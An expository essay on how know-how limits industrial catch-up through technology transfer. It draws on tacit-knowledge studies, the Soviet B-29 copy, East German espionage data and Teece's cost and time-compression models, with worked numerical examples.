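# Absorbing Foreign Technology: How Know-How Limits the Speed of Industrial Catch-Up

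## What has to move when a factory is copied

Technology transfer means passing a production method from people who use it to people who do not. Countries that industrialised late relied on it heavily. Between them, the Soviet Union, China, Japan and South Korea bought whole plants, licensed foreign designs and hired foreign engineers, and the Soviet Union also seized factories. A catch-up ramp is a rapid rise in output achieved mainly by copying production methods already in use elsewhere.

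A copied factory may need years to match the original's output, even with a finished design and an original running at full rate. Building and equipping the new plant takes up part of that time. Much of the rest goes on acquiring know-how, the practical ability to run, repair and adapt a process. In an AI-directed ramp, AI systems would plan and supervise most of a rise in physical production while humans or robots did the labour. Forecasts of such ramps depend on how much of the delay comes from missing know-how, which AI might help to supply, and how much comes from construction and deliveries.

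A working plant depends on its machines, its documents, the skills of its workforce, the routines its managers use to coordinate work, and its links to suppliers. A copy needs some version of all five, and some are harder to transfer than others.

### Machines, suppliers and documents

Equipment is the easiest part of a factory to ship. Technology built into machines, called embodied technology, can spare the recipient a lot of learning. The economist James Bessen's *The Two Faces of Innovation* gives the example of the automatic loom, which the Draper Company introduced in 1895. The loom mechanised key weaving tasks, so weavers had less to learn, and it became the standard choice for new mills in the American South, which had no experienced textile workers to hire.

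But a machine also depends on what surrounds it. During the Second World War, General Electric engineers had six months to redesign a British jet engine into the first American one. When they unpacked it, their wrenches did not fit its nuts and bolts, and they had to grind the wrenches wider to open the engine, according to GE's own account, *The Story of the 1st US Jet Engine*.

A factory's surroundings also include its suppliers. A plant that buys a special wire from a firm down the road can send back a bad batch the same afternoon, while a copy on another continent may have to find a new source or learn to draw the wire itself. In *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, Kogut and Zander (2003) speculate that Italian firms invest little abroad for a country of Italy's wealth because they depend on their surroundings in this way, with much of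 what they know lying in close ties within regional networks.

Codified knowledge is written down in drawings, manuals, formulas or software, such as the wiring diagram of a loom or the recipe for a grade of steel. Kogut and Zander separate facts ("inventory consists of 100 items") from procedures (reorder when 25 remain). Blueprints contain mostly facts and manuals contain procedures, but even a blueprint can lack information that nobody identified or could easily express. They cite a transfer of aircraft technology to Japan in which engineers and workers travelled as well.

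Economists were slow to measure these costs. Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model of innovation assumed that passing on technical knowledge costs nothing. By 1969, Arrow was suggesting that the cost of communication is a fundamental influence on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first user to the rest of an industry. *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) followed up on that suggestion by measuring the cost of transfer, which ranged from 2 to 59 percent of total project cost in the projects studied.

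*Information and Economic Behavior* (Arrow 1973), a lecture to the Federation of Swedish Industries, offers one reason why the cost can be high. Every organisation builds up what Arrow calls a code, the signals, forms and habits of communication that its members share. New members have to learn the code, and can then reuse it with little effort but cannot sell it to anybody else. A drawing from one factory is in effect a message in that factory's code. Fitters elsewhere may spend months trying to meet a tight tolerance that the factory's own fitters know is a formality.

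### Skills, and a laser that nobody built from the literature

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. A machinist uses it when he hears that a cutting tool is about to fail but can't say what changed in the sound. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his starting point from *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell".

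In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) used the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, to examine how much this matters to somebody with a full set of documents. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, after two years of military secrecy. It was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built one before could put together the simpler version in a few days. It also gave a clear test of whether knowledge had been transferred, because a copy either worked or did not.

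In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then checked the list against a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country, a set of grant applications and a search of citations. He found no laboratories he had missed. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

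No one interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from the Canadian originators, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Of the twelve links traced, four involved a longer staff move. Every source of useful help had built the device. The interviews also turned up two reports of people who failed after learning from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

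The missing knowledge included which parts of the specification to ignore. One source laboratory gave out the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins puts the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. In another case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant, and only an experienced visitor from the Canadian laboratory spotted it.

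Collins acknowledged that he chose the case to illustrate an argument and thought it unusually suitable, because the field was new and few of its skills had become part of ordinary training. He allowed that someone working from print might reinvent the device, and a British and a French laboratory had been within about six months of the Canadians on one version. Secrecy also makes the result harder to interpret, because the laboratories competed and a member of the originating group admitted that its articles were never meant to let anyone else build the device. Later articles were fuller. One had scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the American team that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors.

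These were single devices, and getting one to work is easier than making thousands at a steady rate, as a factory must. But a paid supplier has less reason to hold back information than a rival scientist does. The Canadians gave their commercial licensees engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy, which suggests that they did not expect the drawings alone to be enough.

### Unwritten knowledge and knowledge that resists writing

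The word "tacit" covers two different problems. Some knowledge is missing from the manual because nobody has put it there. Other knowledge would be hard to put there however much anyone tried. In later work, Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, sorts what people pick up by personal contact into five kinds:

- Concealed knowledge: the expert keeps back the tricks of the trade, or the journal has no room for them.
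- Mismatched salience: the two sides watch different variables, so the expert does not see what needs saying and the learner does not know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge: pointing or showing works where words and diagrams fail.
- Unrecognised knowledge: the expert does something that matters without realising it, and the learner copies the habit.
- Uncognizable knowledge: people exercise an ability, such as speaking their own language, without knowing how they do it, and pass it on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

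Collins studied attempts to measure how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. A Moscow group had reported very high values for some twenty years, and no laboratory outside Moscow had measured values nearly as high. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then worked with them in Glasgow, without success. After another week together in June 1999, the Glasgow group got a value above 100 million.

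Some of the know-how they had lacked was easy to state. The Russian hung the crystal on a very short thread and ran the trial measurements at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time and left time for more attempts. Other parts were harder to put into words. The thread needed grease, and a published book even mentioned pork fat, but there were no words for the right amount. An experienced member of the group judged it by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal.

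Where knowledge has merely gone unwritten, the remedy is to find it and write it down. Somebody watches the old plant at work, asks why each step is there, varies the steps that nobody can explain and records the results. Collins suggests an easy addition to the record, which is to note how many attempts the first success took and how many it usually takes now, as a measure of difficulty. A new team that knows to expect dozens of failures is less likely to give up after five.

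In Bessen's model, teaching a technology in person costs K × c(L), where K is the amount of knowledge to be taught, L is the number of learners, and c is a convex function. Doubling the class more than doubles the cost because, although the teacher can address everyone at once, each learner makes different mistakes and needs separate correction. Codifying the knowledge in writing is a fixed expense that lowers the cost of teaching each further learner, so it is worthwhile when many people will use the result. A country planning twenty copies of a plant therefore has a stronger reason to write a thorough manual than one planning a single copy.

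When know-how is hard to write down, operators have to work beside someone who already has it for long enough to learn it. The alternative is to design the process so that it doesn't need the skill, as the Draper Company did with weaving. Collins makes the same point about experiments, where "turnkey" packaging can remove the need for tacit knowledge. In industry, a turnkey plant is a factory that a supplier designs, equips and hands over ready to run.

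The boundary between the two problems moves as people come to understand a process better and can explain habits they had never noticed. Experts disagree about whether every skill can eventually be explained, but a planner need not settle this, because a new process will always have some steps that its own operators cannot yet explain.

### Routines, and what the recipient already knows

Some knowledge belongs to no single worker. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes a collective form of tacit knowledge that individuals draw from their society. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had made a related argument about firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, its central concept is the routine, a regular way of doing things that is to an organisation what a skill is to a person and also serves as the organisation's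 memory. Nicolai Foss (2009), in *Bounded Rationality or Skilled Performance?*, reads the book as above all about productive knowledge that is tacit and specific to one firm.

A factory's routines include how one shift hands over to the next and who may stop the line when a gauge drifts. Levitt and March (1988) list imitation, education and the movement of personnel among the ways routines spread. They also observe that a routine preserves the lessons of experience without the history behind them. People can follow a routine without knowing that history as long as conditions stay the same. But a copied plant with different ore or a less reliable power supply may need to change a routine, and its managers will not know which parts are safe to change.

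How quickly the recipient copes with any of this depends on what it already knows. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge. In one of their examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, mill staff who have run power looms for years can tell which features of a new loom will suit their yarn. Firms build this capacity through their own research, through manufacturing experience and by sending people for technical training.

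A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know individually. A firm can appoint a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside technology and explains it to colleagues, but they need enough background to use the explanation. Employees also need to know who else can help with a given problem. A plant that hires one brilliant foreign-trained engineer therefore gains little absorptive capacity if nobody on the shop floor can act on the engineer's advice.

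Cohen and Levinthal were writing about innovation, and a plant can match an existing process with less expertise. Still, Collins saw the same pattern in copying, where the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had.

### Adding up the time

Rated capacity is the output a plant was designed to produce in normal operation. Start-up is the period from first production to sustained output near that figure. A steelworks rated at a million tonnes a year that makes 600,000 tonnes in its second year is still in start-up, even if every furnace is lit. The time a copy takes can then be written as a sum:

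time to full output = search and negotiation + design, delivery and construction + start-up

Suppose a buyer spends nine months choosing a supplier and signing a contract, thirty months getting the plant designed, delivered and built, and eighteen months on start-up, for a total of 57 months. *Statistical Parameters in Planning Aero-Engine Production* (Atkinson and Harris, 1963) found that the build-up to planned peak output took roughly eighteen months in one aero-engine case, with variation between firms. Halving the time for design, delivery and construction cuts the total to 42 months and raises start-up's share from about a third to more than two-fifths. Faster building does not reduce the know-how problem, and may make it worse if the operators had been using the construction period to train.

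The sum describes one plant. Assimilation is one plant's mastery of a new technology, as when a mill gets its weavers to run automatic looms at the designed speed, whereas diffusion would be the adoption of those looms across the Southern mills. Even after a country has assimilated a process in one plant, somebody has to carry the know-how to the next. Most of the British laser laboratories learned directly or indirectly from one well-resourced government laboratory and hardly at all from each other, mainly because they felt they were competitors. When Collins told one laboratory about useful progress at another, the first made no attempt to get in touch.

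## Choosing a channel: whole plants, licences, subsidiaries, hired engineers or copied machines

A country or firm that wants a process already running elsewhere can buy a finished plant, license the design, let the foreign owner open a subsidiary, or hire engineers who know the work. It can also copy a machine or steal the documents. Each channel leaves out some of the know-how, and the recipient has to supply the missing part during start-up. The owner can also limit the choice, since some will build a plant abroad but won't license the design.

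### Buying the plant or hiring the people

The buyer of a turnkey plant receives machines, drawings and manuals, and the supplier's crew often runs the plant for a period while training local staff. The supplier keeps most of the reasoning behind the design, such as why a reactor has its particular diameter and which alternatives failed. Production can start soon after construction ends because the crew has started similar plants before. Reaching rated capacity later depends on the buyer's own operators, who may still need the supplier for spare parts and for faults the manual doesn't cover. Their country may also need the supplier to design its next plant.

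Hired engineers can pass on unwritten know-how by working beside the new crew. But each engineer knows only part of the process, and the former employer keeps the patents, the rest of the team and its routines. The recipient still has to design or order the equipment, so first output will usually take longer than with a turnkey plant. When the contracts end, the recipient keeps only the know-how its own people have learned. Recipients can combine hired engineers with turnkey plants, as the Soviet Union did between 1928 and 1933.

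### What owners license and what they keep

A licence gives the buyer a legal right to use a process, usually with documents and sometimes with visits from the licensor's engineers. The buyer builds and runs the plant, so reaching first output depends heavily on the buyer's own ability. Afterwards the buyer may owe royalties, and may have no right to the licensor's later improvements.

In a wholly owned subsidiary, the foreign firm runs the new plant itself. It can send experienced staff and has little reason to withhold anything, so output may rise quickly even where local firms know nothing about the process. Local workers learn to operate the plant, but the parent decides what the plant makes and whether it expands. A joint venture divides ownership between the foreign firm and a local partner.

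Kogut and Zander examined how owners choose between these arrangements. They began with a published list of 100 major Swedish innovations, kept those from 1960 onwards, and sent questionnaires to engineers who knew each one's history. The replies covered 35 innovations, including a milk steriliser, a hydraulic rock drill and a telephone exchange. The owners had transferred the ability to manufacture them to foreign sites 82 times. Of these transfers, 41 went to wholly owned subsidiaries, 26 to licensees, 12 to joint ventures and 3 to partners under other contracts.

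To measure codifiability, the questionnaire asked whether someone could write a useful manual for the process, whether extensive documentation already existed, and how far software controlled production. For teachability, it asked whether new workers could learn the job easily from skilled colleagues or a full set of blueprints, whether training was quick, and whether ordinary schooling was enough preparation. A complexity scale added up the importance of four kinds of manufacturing step, from chemical and heat treatment to assembly. Kogut and Zander put the answers on a common scale, summed them, and estimated the odds that a transfer went to a subsidiary:

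log odds of a subsidiary = constant − 0.32 × codifiability − 0.21 × teachability + 0.26 × complexity + small terms for the technology's age and earlier transfers

A process one standard deviation easier to codify (2.25 points on the codifiability score) had about half the odds of going to a subsidiary (e to the power −0.72 is 0.49). That would reduce an even chance to about one in three. A one-standard-deviation rise in teachability had a similar effect. Greater complexity raised the odds of a subsidiary, while age and the number of earlier transfers made no significant difference.

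Kogut and Zander conclude that firms are better at passing difficult knowledge to their own units than to outsiders. They also suggest that owners may have held on to such processes because they hoped to build future products on them. The data cannot show whether subsidiaries reached full output sooner than licensees would have, and the study did not measure the recipients' abilities. Whatever their reason, these owners tended to avoid licensing processes that were hard to teach, and a buyer who insists on licensing one should budget for long visits and training.

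When Kogut and Zander grouped joint ventures with subsidiaries, the statistical relationships weakened. This may be because few licences were left for comparison, but they preferred the explanation that a boundary remains between the partners' knowledge even inside a shared company.

### How Japan screened its licences

According to the National Academies, Japanese government and industry after 1945 preferred to buy foreign technology at arm's length rather than rely on imports or foreign investment. Two laws allowed the state to enforce this preference.

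The first, a foreign-exchange law of 1949, controlled payments abroad. It was too restrictive for all but small technology purchases, according to Goode (1975), in *Japan's Postwar Experience with Technology Transfer*, so larger contracts came under a second law. The Government of Japan's *Law concerning Foreign Investment* (1950) covered technology contracts with payments running for more than a year. It set up the screening as follows:

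1. A Foreign Investment Commission published a list of the technologies it wanted from abroad.
2. The Japanese buyer and the foreign owner submitted their contract for validation. Going ahead without it could bring up to three years in prison.
3. Officials favoured contracts that would improve the balance of payments soonest or help develop essential industries. They had to reject unfair terms and could attach conditions of their own.
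4. Validation authorised the buyer to send the agreed payments abroad.

The last step gave officials bargaining power. A foreign owner who wanted royalties in dollars needed their consent, so officials could ask for better terms first. An owner with two Japanese firms bidding for the same process could not just take the higher offer, because officials could refuse to validate it.

In practice the Ministry of International Trade and Industry usually made the decision, and until at least the early 1960s its officials reviewed applications case by case. Goode finds that up to 1955 they worried most about scarce foreign currency and favoured basic and export industries. Later they approved purchases across a wider range of industries, including consumer goods, but paid more attention to avoiding conflict between domestic competitors.

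Much of the technology Japan bought at first was fairly old. In 1956, 48 percent of the technologies in the larger contracts had first been used in industry before or during the Second World War. By 1966 the share was 16 percent. Many purchases also involved imported machines. By Goode's figures, about three-quarters of the chemical industry's imported machinery, and nearly two-fifths of the steel industry's, was linked to purchased technology. Japan seldom bought management methods. A 1961 survey listed 386 transfers of production processes and only 25 of management technology. Goode thinks management technology is often too bound up with the firm that uses it to be sold separately.

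Kiyota and Okazaki (2005), in *Foreign Technology Acquisition Policy and Firm Performance in Japan, 1957-1970*, found that the government screened applications by the firm's industry and its past experience of buying technology. As a result, inefficient firms with long experience tended to acquire more technology until the rules loosened. The purchases still improved the firms' performance, although that does not show that officials chose better than an open market would have. Such a system needs domestic firms that can build and run a plant largely from documents. Japan had such firms, and its steelmakers even improved the oxygen process they licensed.

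### Copying a bomber without the factory

Reverse engineering means working back from a finished product or machine to a design and a way of making it. The copier can measure the object but lacks the original maker's drawings, tolerances, material recipes and production experience.

The Soviet Union obtained a long-range bomber by copying the American B-29. In 1944 three flyable B-29s landed in the Soviet far east after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the aircraft within two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how the bureau took one aircraft apart, grounded another as a reference and kept a third flying to gather data and prepare test crews. Special teams weighed, photographed and measured each part, analysed its material and drew it in metric units. The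 bureau then sent the parts to factories to be reproduced.

About 900 factories and research institutes took part, according to CBS News. They measured some 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings. The main assembly plant was in Kazan, and plants in Kuibyshev and Moscow later added to production. The first copy, the Tu-4, left the Kazan plant in February 1947, twenty months after the order, and flew in May. By 1950 more than 270 were in service.

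Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American thicknesses, so engineers could not simply convert the measurements to metric. A sheet one-sixteenth of an inch thick is about 1.59 millimetres. If the nearest Soviet sheets were 1.5 and 1.8 millimetres, the thinner one would be 6 percent lighter but might be too weak, and the thicker one would be 13 percent heavier. Engineers had to work out how strong each aluminium part needed to be before choosing a thickness. They kept the whole aircraft within one percent of its target weight.

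Other materials were harder still, because chemists had to identify American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants and then find ways to make them. The system that aimed the guns remotely used analogue computers with parts and switches that Soviet industry had never made. Tupolev did not let suppliers substitute their own designs, because changing one part could force changes to the parts around it.

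The copiers were experienced. The Soviet Union had led the world in building large bombers in the 1930s, and Tupolev's bureau was already designing a new one. Soviet factories had also made American Wright engines under licence for years. The copiers replaced the B-29's Wright engine with a Soviet one, so the copy's most demanding mechanical part drew on know-how gained under that licence. The Soviet engine still had some of the American engine's early faults, including fires.

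The project also moved quickly because the state gave it extreme priority. Employees worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, under the supervision of Stalin's secret police chief, and Tupolev had been a prisoner until 1941. The state could commandeer hundreds of suppliers, which a firm copying a competitor's machine cannot do, so two years is a poor guide to how long an ordinary project would take. The Soviet industry owed Boeing nothing, but it had no one to ask for help when the copy failed.

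### What stolen information added

Spies can obtain documents containing information that an object alone does not reveal. East Germany relied heavily on spies, partly because Western export controls denied it advanced goods. Its firms could request specific material from the foreign intelligence service. In November 1986 the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered material on chip manufacture in May 1988 and the technology for the chip itself that September, nearly two years after the request.

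Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured how such information affected the total factor productivity of whole industries, meaning their output relative to all measured inputs combined. They estimate that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German productivity had been 40 percent of the Western level with the spying, it would have been about 35 percent without it.

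Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper, an earlier version of the study, describes an intelligence service database of 189,725 items from informants, each tagged with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors. They compared the number of items received for each sector over three years, relative to its output, with the change in the sector's productivity gap over the next three, controlling for patenting and the initial gap. Sectors could have attracted spies because they were about to change anyway, so a further test used only the flow of items predicted from informants already active in 1970, and it gave a somewhat larger effect.

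The gains were concentrated in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West. The estimated effect of each unit of information was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gap as in the quarter with the largest gap, where Glitz and Meyersson could not distinguish the effect from zero. Engineers in the weaker sectors presumably lacked the know-how to use the information. Most of the benefit also came from a few items. Evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of the material they assessed as "very valuable", and that category had by far the largest effect.

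East German electronics received more stolen information than any other sector but still fell further behind West German electronics. According to the working paper, West German productivity in the sector was 376 percent above the East German level in 1972 and 416 percent above it in 1989. The paper estimates that the gap would have reached 562 percent without espionage. Sectors that received more stolen information also later filed fewer patents, which suggests that copying displaced some of the research that would have helped them absorb the next technology.

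### Matching the channel to the recipient

The choice of channel changes how long each stage in the previous section's sum takes. A turnkey purchase shortens design and the first part of start-up, while a licence leaves more of both to the buyer. Reverse engineering removes the negotiation but adds lengthy measuring and redesign. A recipient with little experience and an urgent need for output has most to gain from a turnkey plant or a subsidiary, if the supplier's people stay long enough to train the operators. One with strong engineers and more time can take a licence and keep control of what follows. Recipients can also change channels over time, as Korean firms did when their own abilities grew. The table's speed ratings are judgements based on what each channel delivers, since none of these studies timed the channels against one another.

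| Channel | Existing ability it requires | Fit when output is urgent | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnkey plant | Low for first output, higher for reaching and holding rated capacity | Good | Spare parts, difficult repairs and the design of the next plant |
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Low, since the owner brings its own staff and routines | Good, if the owner is willing to invest | The owner controls products, expansion and improvements |
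| Joint venture | Moderate, since the local partner must learn from the foreign one | Fair to good | Shared control, with some knowledge staying on the foreign side |
| Hired engineers | Moderate, with local staff able to work beside them and learn | Fair, and better alongside purchased equipment | Ends with the contracts if local staff have learned the work |
| Licence | High, unless the contract includes long visits and training | Fair for experienced firms, poor for beginners | Royalties, and possibly no access to later improvements |
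| Reverse engineering | Very high, including command of materials and related products | Poor, except with extreme priority | None on the owner, but no help with faults or new versions |
| Espionage | High, with a sector already near the leader's level | Poor, since useful items arrive unpredictably | A continuing need for new information, and weaker research at home |

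## Estimating what a transfer costs, how long it takes and what haste adds

A buyer who has chosen a channel still needs a budget and a completion date. Much of the early evidence on costs and timing comes from two easily confused papers by the economist David Teece, both issued as Stanford working papers in 1976 and published in journals in 1977. The paper in the *Economic Journal* measures transfer cost, which is what the supplier and the recipient spend on passing on and absorbing know-how, excluding buildings, machines and licence fees. The paper in *Management Science* measures how much more a project costs when its managers hurry it.

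### Measuring transfer cost

To measure transfer cost, Teece added up the resources that 26 transfers had used. American multinationals had carried them out, sending manufacturing technology for chemicals, petroleum refining and machinery to plants in other countries. The total covers four kinds of spending:

- Exchanges before engineering begins, in which the supplier explains the technology and the theory behind it.
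- Engineering work to hand over the process or product design and fit it to the new plant.
- The time and expenses of research staff who solve unexpected problems or adapt the technology. The cost of inventing it in the first place does not count.
- Training before start-up, plus the extra manufacturing costs that the plant runs up while its operators learn the process and remove its faults.

Transfer costs averaged 19 percent of total project cost, the figure later writers usually cite, but ranged from 2 to 59 percent. For a $200 million plant, the average would be $38 million and the range $4 million to $118 million, so a planner needs some idea of where in the range a project will fall.

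Part of the spread may simply reflect differences in project size. If a $200 million refinery and a $20 million machine shop each spend $5 million on engineering, visits and training, that is 2.5 percent of the refinery's cost and 25 percent of the machine shop's, though the learning may have been equally hard. Estimating the hours of engineering, visits and training directly is safer, and the percentages can then be used to check the answer.

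The extra manufacturing costs grow with the length of start-up. Suppose a new plant spends $4 million in its first month making goods that an experienced plant would make for $2.5 million. If the extra $1.5 million a month falls steadily to zero over 18 months, the total is about $13.5 million. A 12-month start-up would reduce that to about $9 million. The owner also loses the profit on whatever the plant fails to produce while it runs below rated capacity. Teece's measure excludes this loss, which may well be larger than the extra manufacturing costs.

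The suppliers in these transfers wanted the new plant to work. A recipient without the owner's help, like the engineers who copied the B-29, should expect to spend more on finding things out.

### Why the second copy costs less

According to a United Nations University review of later research, Teece's transfers cost more when the technology was complex or the recipient's technology lagged far behind the supplier's. The first transfer of a technology also cost significantly more than later ones. Costs tended to be lower for older technologies and for recipients with more manufacturing experience. Users of an old process have usually found most of its faults and written down the remedies, and an experienced recipient knows what to ask.

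The saving on repeat transfers is the most useful of these results for a country planning many plants. During a first transfer, the supplier's engineers find out which drawings confuse outsiders and which pump fails in the local climate. They arrive at the second plant with corrected drawings, a list of likely faults and a tested training course. Eden, Levitas and Martinez (1997), in *The Production, Transfer and Spillover of Technology*, note that the cost of providing know-how depends on knowledge of routines and falls with repeated dealings. The country therefore has a reason to keep the same people on both sides for the second plant, even if another supplier offers a slightly lower price.

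Changing the design reduces the saving. According to Indian evidence in the United Nations University review, the supplier's cost is lowest when it only has to copy and ship existing drawings and specifications. The cost is higher when the supplier has to train people, and higher still when it has to modify the process for a smaller market or different local resources. A second plant that is half the size and runs on a different grade of ore is closer to a first transfer.

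The saving also takes time, because a plant can benefit only from lessons already learned at another. Suppose the first of three identical plants has a transfer cost of $40 million and each repeat costs 25 percent less than the one before (a percentage invented for the example). Building them in sequence costs 40 + 30 + 22.5 = $92.5 million. If three teams start at once and learn nothing from each other, the cost is $120 million.

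But if each plant starts a year after the last, the second plant's output arrives 12 months later than it could have and the third's 24 months later. The country gives up 36 plant-months of production to save $27.5 million, or about $760,000 for each plant-month. If a plant earns more than that in a month, building all three at once is better. A compromise is to start one plant several months ahead of the others and send its corrections to the other sites as they are made.

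### What suppliers charge for, and what buyers leave out

The resources a transfer uses are only part of what the supplier wants to recover in its price. The management scholar Farok Contractor, whose work the United Nations University review also covers, divides a supplier's costs into three types: direct costs (travel, training, staff and documents), opportunity costs, and the money already spent on developing the technology. One opportunity cost is the risk that the recipient becomes a competitor, but most suppliers do not see their recipients as much of a threat. For small suppliers, a more important opportunity cost is often the time of skilled engineers, who could have been earning more on other work.

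Governments have tried to push these prices down, as Japan did by screening licences. Colombia reviewed 395 contracts between 1967 and 1971, rejected 61, and renegotiated the rest to cut royalties by 40 percent, or $8 million a year. Indirect evidence suggests that Latin American countries lowered their payments without any apparent drop in the flow of technology.

The results were worse in India, where European suppliers who faced limits on payment offered narrower and more fragmented know-how. One supplier said the Indian firm received "dies, drawings, specifications", a tiny fraction of the technology. The training provided under contracts can shrink while the number of contracts holds steady, so a government that counts only contracts and royalties will not notice the decline.

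Recipients also economise on learning. In a study of Indian firms that bought technology from Britain, suppliers believed in 40 percent of cases that the recipient had not absorbed the know-how on offer. One supplier complained that a recipient cut training costs wherever it could, and one recipient admitted it had underestimated how much specialised knowledge it needed. Of the more than 600 petroleum exploration contracts examined in another study, only 14 percent provided for any training, local employment or local technical services.

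A low transfer cost is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The technology may have been easy to learn, or the buyer may have skipped training and then borne the cost of a longer start-up.

### The price of hurrying

*Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, the *Management Science* paper, covers 20 projects to set up plants abroad with American technology. The evidence came from managers, who estimated what each project would have cost on other schedules. The curve that Teece used to describe the tradeoff is:

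C = V·exp[φ/(t/α − 1)]

C is the cost of the project, and t is the time it takes. V is the cost without time pressure, and α is the minimum time, however much is spent. The constant φ (phi) sets how steeply the cost rises as t is shortened, and "exp" means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. When t is many times α, the power is close to zero and the cost is close to V. As t approaches α, t/α − 1 shrinks towards zero and the cost rises without limit.

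The time-cost elasticity is the percentage rise in a project's cost when its duration is cut by one percent. Differentiating the curve gives:

elasticity = φ × (t/α) / (t/α − 1)²

Suppose a project has a minimum time of 12 months and a φ of 0.5. At 24 months, t/α − 1 is 1, so the cost is V × e^0.5, or 1.65V. At 18 months, t/α − 1 is 0.5, so the cost is V × e^1, or 2.72V. Cutting the schedule by six months therefore raises the cost by about 65 percent. It also raises the elasticity from 1 to 3, so the next month is even more expensive to save. The table shows the same project on other schedules, with V at $100 million.

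| Duration | Cost | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | $128 million | 0.4 |
| 30 months | $140 million | 0.6 |
| 24 months | $165 million | 1.0 |
| 18 months | $272 million | 3.0 |
| 15 months | $739 million | 10.0 |

Shortening the schedule from 36 months to 30 costs about $11 million, while shortening it from 24 to 18 costs $107 million. The cost rises because people in a hurry pour foundations before the design is final and then have to break some of them up. They also order equipment before the tests are complete and put extra crews on the site, who get in each other's way.

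Edwin Mansfield, whose grant funded Teece's transfer-cost study, had estimated similar tradeoffs for innovation projects. His median elasticity, usually cited as 1.75, implies that finishing in 10 percent less time raises the cost by about 20 percent. The example above happens to have a similar elasticity, averaging about 1.74 over the cut from 24 months to 18.

*Time-Cost Tradeoffs* found higher elasticities for large projects, for projects by larger firms, and for technologies that nobody had used commercially before. The last result is a second reason to repeat a design, since a familiar one is also cheaper to hurry. When a team orders equipment early, it will probably choose the right equipment for a proven process but has to guess for a new one.

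Suppose φ is 0.8 for a new process and 0.3 for a repeat, again with a minimum time of 12 months. Cutting the schedule from 24 months to 18 would then raise the cost of the new plant by 123 percent and the cost of the repeat by 35 percent. A country in a hurry could therefore build its first plant at an ordinary pace and speed up construction of the later ones.

### Projects that could have been faster and cheaper

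Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, found a very different result when they estimated elasticities for 459 oil and gas investment projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010. About 88 percent of the projects had negative elasticities, meaning that a faster project would have cost less. On average, a firm could have saved $6.3 million on a project by finishing a month sooner. Haste would have raised the cost of only 12 percent of the projects.

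The two studies addressed different questions. Teece's managers were imagining the same project on another schedule, and they probably assumed it would be run competently on each. They also had little reason to admit that their own project had wasted six months. The oil and gas projects had actually taken place, and real projects lose time to late drawings, missing permits and crews waiting for a delivery. Such delays raise the cost with no benefit, because the owner keeps paying for site staff, hired cranes and interest.

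Teece's curve has no place for such costs. With φ above zero, a longer schedule always makes the project cheaper, even if it drags on for ten years. A small addition to the formula allows for them:

C = V·exp[φ/(t/α − 1)] + k × t

where k is what the owner pays for each month the project stays open. Take the same project as before and set k at $2 million. The total is then $308 million at 18 months, $213 million at 24, $199 million at 32 and $214 million at 48. The cheapest schedule is about 32 months. An owner who is heading for 48 months can save time and $15 million together, while one who is already at 24 months will pay heavily for any further cut. Both studies could be right if Teece's managers were describing projects that were already on the fast side of the cheapest schedule and most of the oil and gas projects were on the slow side. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida themselves say that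 such inefficiencies do not disprove the cost of haste, only that it is less common than the research literature had assumed.

Another, less encouraging explanation is that well-run projects tend to be both quick and cheap. Imagine that one firm finishes a refinery in 24 months for $200 million and another finishes a similar one in 36 months for $280 million. If the gap comes from the faster firm's better managers and more reliable suppliers, the slower firm would not save $80 million just by setting its deadline a year earlier. It might meet that deadline by skipping tests, and then have to fix the resulting problems during start-up.

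Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that firms came closer to the efficient speed when they were larger, had more experienced management and invested more in research. Projects in richer and more politically stable countries also did better. These associations fit the idea that ability accounts for part of the apparent saving. A late-industrialising country is likely to be short of several of these advantages, so it may have more delay to remove and find it harder to do so.

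Teece's finding that haste cost larger firms more is consistent with the other results on firm size. A firm that already works near its best speed has no idle time left to cut, so it can only go faster by paying for overtime and accepting more mistakes, while a disorganised firm can save a month by getting its drawings out on time.

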